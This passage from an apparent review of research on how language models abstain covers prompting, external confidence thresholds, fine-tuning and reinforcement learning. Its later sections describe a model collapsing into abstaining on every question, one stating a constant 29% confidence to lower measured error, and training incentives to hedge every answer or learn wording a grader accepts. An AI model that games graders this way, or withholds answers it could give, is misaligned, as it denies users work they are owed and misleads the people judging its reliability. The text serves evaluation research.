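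Their evidence of poor self-knowledge is harder to explain away. When asked why they had abstained, the models said in at least 94.6% of cases that the problem had no answer, rather than that they couldn't solve it. In the handbook example, this would be like replying "The company has no study leave figure" when the truthful reply is "The handbook does not say". The wording of the option may have encouraged the mistake, because "Unknown" in these problem sets normally means that the facts don't settle the conclusion. An option such as "I can't work this out" would have tested abstention more cleanly, though the researchers found that models chose "I don't know" about as often as "Unknown".

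### Checks for any abstention score

A reader can apply these checks to a model report, a leaderboard or a paper:

1. Find the denominator of any error or hallucination rate. If it isn't stated, use the shares of right, wrong and withheld answers instead.
2. Find out whether the questions had answers. Abstaining on 60% of unanswerable questions is too little, and abstaining on 60% of answerable ones may be far too much.
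3. Read the prompt. A line that names the abstention reply, an "Unknown" option or a warning to be careful can change the rate by tens of points, so results from different prompts aren't comparable.
4. Look for a second run in which the model had to answer. Without one, nobody can tell how many right answers the abstentions cost.
5. Compare the score with two simple strategies, answering everything and abstaining on everything, at the same error penalty.
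6. If the report claims that the model responds to the stakes, look for at least two thresholds with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Abstention should rise with the threshold, and a question that the model declines at 50% should not get an answer at 90%.
7. Check how the grader counted unfinished replies, policy refusals and labelled guesses. Each of these can pass for caution.
8. Note the exact model version, its reasoning setting and the date. A result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

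## Changing the model's behaviour by prompting and training

A developer whose model guesses too often can reword the prompt, add a check to decide which answers to release, or train the model itself. Rewording the prompt takes almost no effort. A check requires labelled examples, and training requires those plus computing time and access to the model's weights.

### Prompting with stated payoffs

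Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested a prompt with three parts. It gives the scoring rule (1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 0.4 for "I don't know"), asks for a confidence between 0 and 1, and lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. This is more than the 0.4 points for abstaining when p is above 70%.

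They compared this prompt with two simpler methods on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. One was a plain instruction to say "I don't know" if the model truly didn't know. The other asked for a confidence figure and released the most confident answers, up to the same coverage as I-CALM. Whenever a model said "I don't know", it also had to give a best guess, which the researchers recorded separately. The last column counts all the right answers a model produced, including those guesses, and gives the share that it committed to:

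| Model and method | Coverage | Selective risk | Share of right answers it committed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" instruction | 29.0% | 22.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, most confident answers | 56.4% | 32.3% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, "I don't know" instruction | 70.4% | 32.5% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, most confident answers | 70.6% | 33.0% | 85.2% |
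| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, "I don't know" instruction | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, most confident answers | 44.7% | 57.1% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 80.5% |

I-CALM made GPT-5 mini's answers considerably more reliable. When simply asked the questions, the model answered 97% of them and got 53% of those answers wrong. With I-CALM, 35.5% of the answers it gave were wrong. But under the payoffs in the prompt, answering scores better than abstaining only if fewer than 30% of the answers given are wrong. GPT-5 mini averaged about 0.34 points per question with I-CALM and would have earned 0.4 by always abstaining. Ranking its answers by confidence also worked slightly better than I-CALM, which had its clearest advantage on Llama.

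Each part of the prompt affected how often GPT-5 mini answered. Removing the payoffs raised coverage from 56% to 76% and selective risk from 36% to 43%. Removing the principles raised them to 68% and 42%. Removing the request for a confidence figure instead cut coverage to 25%.

Including payoffs in the prompt mattered much more than their size. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.2 to 0.8 points moves the confidence threshold for answering from 60% to 90%, but GPT-5 mini still answered about 60% of questions under I-CALM. In a version without the principles, about 42% of the answers given were still wrong after the penalty for an error rose from 1 point to 100. The prompt therefore makes the model more cautious, but a developer can't control how cautious by changing the payoffs.

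I-CALM also helped little on questions the model mostly got wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, it reduced the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 100% to 74%, but the error rate among those answers (selective risk) only fell from 87.3% to 87.1%.

### Guesses that follow "I don't know"

The plain instruction produces many admit-then-guess replies, so the reported accuracy depends heavily on whether the grader credits the guesses. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions outright and got 22% of those wrong, so it gave right answers outright to about 23% of all questions. These make up 46.8% of all its right answers in the table, so it also guessed correctly after "I don't know" on about 26% of all questions. A grader that credits the guesses would report an accuracy of about 48%, and one that treats these replies as abstentions would report about 23%.

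About 36% of the guesses that followed "I don't know" were right. Blind guessing at open-ended questions would rarely do so well, so the model must often have had partial knowledge or a useful clue. Lenient grading may have inflated the figure. In a preliminary experiment on the same questions, Zong and colleagues accepted any reply that contained a reference answer or was contained in one, which could count a vague guess as right. There is also some doubt about which model produced these figures, because an appendix gives GPT-5 mini's identifier as GPT-5.5.

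Llama was more extreme. It answered "I don't know" to 99.8% of the questions, although it got about 30% of them right when simply asked, so that response gave almost no information about which questions it could answer correctly. Anyone who uses such a prompt should keep the guesses and measure how often they are right, since a high rate means the model is withholding answers a user might want.

### A threshold outside the model

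Models respond poorly to a stated threshold t, so a developer can apply it outside the model, as Moon did with a separate program. The program takes the probability the model assigns to its answer being true, uses graded examples to convert it into an estimated chance of being right, and releases the answer only if that chance is above t.

Moon compared using an outside threshold with the "I abstain" prompt. With the threshold at 50% and an error penalty of 1, the outside threshold scored about 0.13 points more per question than the prompt, and all 12 model versions improved. The gain probably came from answering more questions, because there was no clear sign of better choices about which questions to answer. At a threshold of 75%, there was no clear difference between the two methods.

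Converting the raw probability is essential. On OLMo 3 7B, with a penalty of 3, using the raw probability to decide which answers to release lost 0.89 points per question. A conversion based on 100 graded questions reduced the loss to 0.04. With 200 questions there was a gain of 0.02, and with all 2,540 the gain was 0.04. A few hundred graded questions may therefore be enough if they resemble the ones users will ask.

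If they don't, the method can fail badly. Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 75%. The method released answers to 29% of the questions and scored below a model that always abstains, and about 0.28 points per question below the "I abstain" prompt. A conversion fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA was too cautious, but it still beat the prompt at a threshold of 50%.

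Suppose that when a model puts 90% on "true", it is right 80% of the time on trivia but only 40% of the time on obscure facts. A conversion learned from trivia will turn 90% into 80% for both, so a threshold of 75% will release all of those obscure answers, even though most are wrong. An employer would therefore need to learn the conversion from graded questions about its own handbook, including some that the handbook can't answer.

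### Training a separate selector

A developer can also train the component that judges the answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) kept Qwen3-14B as the answering model and trained a copy of it as a *selector*. The selector takes a question and a proposed answer and estimates whether the answer is right. They trained it on 8,000 answers, four for each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, then set its threshold using another 500 questions.

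This method handles lucky guesses sensibly. If guesses of "five days" are right one time in five across many employers, the selector is trained on four failures for every success and should learn to rate such answers at about 20%.

The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%. At a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and an abstention earns nothing, which gives the same incentives as the usual error penalty. NQ-Open is a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, and none of the methods used it for training.

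| Method | TriviaQA: coverage, risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open: coverage, risk | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | 79%, 43% | −0.141 | 57%, 74% | −0.279 |
| Original model's own "true" probability, converted | 20%, 23% | +0.024 | 11%, 64% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 31%, 15% | +0.042 | 10%, 43% | −0.012 |
| Four versions of reinforcement learning | 28–46%, 22–31% | −0.027 to +0.009 | 10–23%, 49–59% | −0.077 to −0.023 |
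| Always abstain | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered 50% more questions than the model's own probability allowed, with fewer errors. The difference was largest at the 85% threshold, where the model's probability let through only two of 2,000 answers. The selector let through 21%, and 11% of those were wrong.

It also improved on the original probability on NQ-Open, but still did slightly worse than giving no answers. It was better at judging which answers were right, but the conversion to a threshold came from TriviaQA and was still wrong for NQ-Open. The gain on TriviaQA was consistent across three training runs, though the study covers only one model and short questions.

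### Fine-tuning the model to abstain

The earlier approach to training a model to abstain was to show it examples of abstention. R-Tuning, from 2024, finds questions the model can't answer, replaces their answers with "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the result. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of R-Tuning as a baseline, sampling 256 replies to each training question and changing the target to "I don't know" only if none was correct.

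That rule counts almost any guessable answer as known. If each guess about study leave has an independent one in five chance of being right, at least one of the 256 will almost certainly be right. The training target would remain "five days", and the model would learn to state its guess plainly. Even with a one in a hundred chance per guess, the probability of at least one correct answer would be 92%.

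Without documents, R-Tuning cut Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers from 61% to 11% of questions, averaged over four question sets, but it also cut right answers from 23% to 10%, and the model abstained on the other 79%. With documents, the same method reduced Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers only from 54% to 49%.

Moon replaced this all-or-nothing rule with estimated probabilities. Some training examples for OLMo 3 7B included a threshold of 50% or 90%, and the target response was an answer only if the model's estimated chance of being right exceeded it. Other examples had no threshold or included an instruction never to abstain.

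The model didn't learn a general rule. It answered 17% of test questions at the 30% threshold, 31% at 50% and 1% at 75%, though it should have answered more at 30% than at 50%. One likely reason is that only about 3% of the training questions had an answer as the target at the 90% threshold, so those examples mostly taught it to abstain. A version trained at four thresholds did better, answering 64%, 27% and 5% of questions at 30%, 50% and 75%.

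Both versions largely stopped abstaining when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question. Coverage at the 75% threshold rose from 1% to 93–94% in the first version and from 5% to 93% in the second. An operator could easily add such a line to make an assistant more concise. Abstention apparently depended on the wording of the training prompts, so a developer should test a trained model with the system prompts that operators actually write.

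The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher at the 75% threshold than it would have by always abstaining. This was one training run, but it is some evidence that this kind of fine-tuning can work.

Moon also tried to train OLMo 3's stated confidence. In two of the three runs, the model learned to state 29% for about 99% of its answers. This reduced the average error in its confidence but made that number useless for telling good answers from bad ones.

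### Training less specific answers

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained models to give only as much detail as they could support, instead of training them to abstain. They asked each model a question 20 times and used the most specific value that at least 16 replies shared as the training target. If the replies gave different dates for Einstein's birth but agreed on 1879, the target was the year. If fewer than 16 replies agreed on any value, the target was "I don't know".

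Their score deducts 1 point for a wrong answer and gives 0 for an abstention. A right answer earns more if it is more precise. On a scale where a range of 1,000 years is worth nothing and an exact day is worth 1, the correct century earns 0.18, the correct decade 0.36 and the correct year

ln(1,000)/ln(365,000) = 0.54

A model that is certain of the year should add a date only if its confidence p in that date is above 77%, since 2p − 1 must exceed 0.54.

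These are the average scores before and after training, for questions about when and where well-known people were born and died:

| Model | Dates | Places |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −0.74 → +0.03 | −0.34 → +0.10 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 → +0.30 | −0.12 → +0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.20 → +0.38 | −0.19 → +0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 → +0.16 | +0.19 → +0.17 |

Much of the gain on dates was possible without training. Cutting every date the original Gemma gave to just the year would have scored 0.30, nearly twice the trained version's score. For Qwen and Ministral, training beat this simple rule, which suggests that they learned to vary the level of detail between questions. The rule had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers chose the best fixed level of detail after seeing the test results.

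Gemma's training, which was meant to reduce guessing, also made it guess more on types of question it hadn't been trained on. Its accuracy on these rose from 25% to 36%, but the original model's answers won more comparisons under a rule that ranks an abstention above an error. In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons that the original won, it had abstained and the trained model had answered wrongly.

The training targets also depend on agreement rather than truth, so a model that habitually guesses "five days" would get that as its target whatever the employer's records contain.

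### Reinforcement learning with credit for abstaining

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies and a grader scores them. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. A reward for the three kinds of reply is

r = +1 if right, 0 if withheld, −1 if wrong

TruthRL uses this reward with GRPO, a method that samples a group of replies to one question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. If a group of G replies contains R right answers and W wrong ones, the average reward is (R − W)/G. An abstention scores 0, which is above average when wrong answers outnumber right ones. Training therefore encourages abstention on questions where fewer than half of the model's attempted answers are right, as an error penalty of 1 implies.

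If eight replies to a question about study leave include one lucky guess of "five", five wrong figures and two abstentions, the average score is −0.5. The abstentions score 0.5 above the average, but the lucky guess scores 1.5 above it, so training reinforces the guess most. Over many employers with different policies, the same guess should be wrong often enough to outweigh this effect. If the training data repeats one question, the model may memorise the answer.

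Wei, Yang and colleagues compared this reward with one that counts an abstention as an error. These are average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four question sets, with retrieved documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | −8.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, abstention counted as an error | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | +4.5 |
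| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | +25.6 |

Counting abstentions as errors produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention. By comparison, TruthRL produced about 8 points fewer right answers and 29 points fewer wrong ones. It still gave more right answers than the untrained model, so it didn't reduce errors just by abstaining. But 30% of its answers were wrong, and with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer it would score below a model that always abstains. A developer who needs that level of caution would have to train with a larger penalty.

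Terven and colleagues tried to make the penalty adjustable by stating different thresholds during training. Their four versions of reinforcement learning differed in how many replies they compared at a time, how many thresholds they used per question, and whether the reward followed the threshold in the prompt or stayed fixed. All four scored far better than the untrained model, but the differences between them were inconclusive. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced coverage by only about two points, whether or not the reward followed the threshold. Twelve of these runs took 23.7 hours on one machine, and the three selector runs took 1.9 hours.

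Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* that rewarding a model for abstaining mainly teaches it to abstain when the prompt mentions that option. As an alternative, they propose an earlier training stage in which the model compares two pieces of reasoning about the same problem and learns which is more trustworthy. Some pairs contain a small model's correct solution and a larger model's wrong one. The labels depend on the reasoning as well as the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer by luck isn't automatically preferred.

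They measured abstention on *AbstentionBench* with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 5.6 points higher with the extra stage than with ordinary training in mathematics. The ordinary training, which gave no credit for abstaining, lowered the score from 70.2 to 64.7 when the prompt invited abstention but raised it from 54.2 to 60.8 when the prompt didn't. So accuracy rewards don't always suppress abstention, although they nearly eliminated it in the TruthRL experiment.

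### Rewards that also score confidence

Damani and colleagues use the scoring rule described earlier, a point for a right answer minus the Brier score, as the reward in their method, RLCR. They report that ordinary reinforcement learning makes calibration worse, while RLCR improves it substantially and keeps accuracy high, including on kinds of question it wasn't trained on. RLCR also did better than separate classifiers trained to rate the answers afterwards.

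This reward doesn't teach abstention. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, so a model can guess at every question without penalty if it states that confidence. A guess with any chance of being right earns more than 0 on average if the stated confidence matches that chance. Training should therefore produce a model that always answers and states its confidence accurately. Anyone who wants the model to abstain below 75% confidence still has to apply that threshold outside the model.

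*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by scoring the confidence the model states during its reasoning as well as its confidence in its answer. The aim is to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

### Collapse into constant abstention

A model trained with an error penalty can end up abstaining on everything. Suppose it can answer 30% of the training questions and the penalty is 3. It averages 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points if it answers everything, 0 if it always abstains, and 0.3 if it answers only what it knows. Always abstaining gives most of the available improvement, and is much easier to learn than recognising which questions the model can answer.

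Comparing replies within a group can then keep the model abstaining. If every reply in a group is an abstention, every reward is 0, so no reply is better than average and the group provides no incentive to try an answer. The model can also get stuck always answering. Terven and colleagues note that when every reply in a group is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount. The comparison cancels this out, so a model that never abstains in training gets no signal about the threshold. GRPO's usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model may counteract either problem, but it doesn't reward good choices about when to answer.

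Moon cites Che and colleagues (2026) as evidence that reinforcement learning can collapse in this way. Fine-tuning on examples can have a similar result. After Moon's first version of threshold training, OLMo 3 abstained on all 300 SimpleQA Verified questions at thresholds of 75% and 90%. Abstaining on every question isn't always a fault, because a model that knows very little about a subject may have no answer that meets a 90% threshold. Testing the model on easy questions that it used to answer correctly would show whether it has stopped distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't.

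### When a grader's mistakes become habits

When a grader makes a mistake during training, the model learns from it, whereas a mistake in a test affects a score. Terven and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs each produced 12,096 replies, far more than anyone would check by hand.

Their grader required an exact match with one of the listed answers, after minor normalisation. A later audit found that 40 of the 62 sampled replies it had marked wrong were correct. The researchers chose the sample to cover different kinds of case, so this isn't an overall error rate, but it shows the direction of the fault. If a grader rejects a share m of right answers at random, an answer with probability p of being right passes with probability p(1 − m). Answering is then worthwhile only when

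p > t/(1 − m)

With a confidence threshold of 75%, a grader that rejects 10% of right answers raises the effective threshold to about 83%. With a threshold of 85%, a grader that rejects 15% of right answers raises it to 100%, so the model gains nothing by answering rather than abstaining, even when it is certain. A strict grader can therefore be enough to make the model collapse into always abstaining, unless the model learns which wording the grader accepts.

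A lenient grader gives a model an incentive to hedge every answer. TruthRL's formula gives 1 to a correct reply, 0 to an "uncertain" one and −1 to a wrong one, so the effect of training depends on how the grader labels a reply that admits ignorance and then guesses. A lenient grader might label such a reply correct if the guess is right and uncertain if it is wrong. Say a model gives eight replies to a question, four with a disclaimer and four without, and one in each set is right. The replies with disclaimers would average (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25, and the others would average (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. Training would therefore push the model towards disclaimers, and it would favour a disclaimed guess over a real abstention, which earns 0.

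The incentives should teach a model to attach a disclaimer to every answer, but none of these training studies reports a model that learned to do so. Terven and colleagues' format rules the habit out, because only the exact reply "IDK" counts as an abstention. With free-text replies, a developer can watch for it by tracking the shares of right and wrong answers that carry a disclaimer during training. If both shares climb towards 100%, the model is hedging to score well, and an employee who reads "my guess is five days" can no longer judge from the wording how far to trust the figure.
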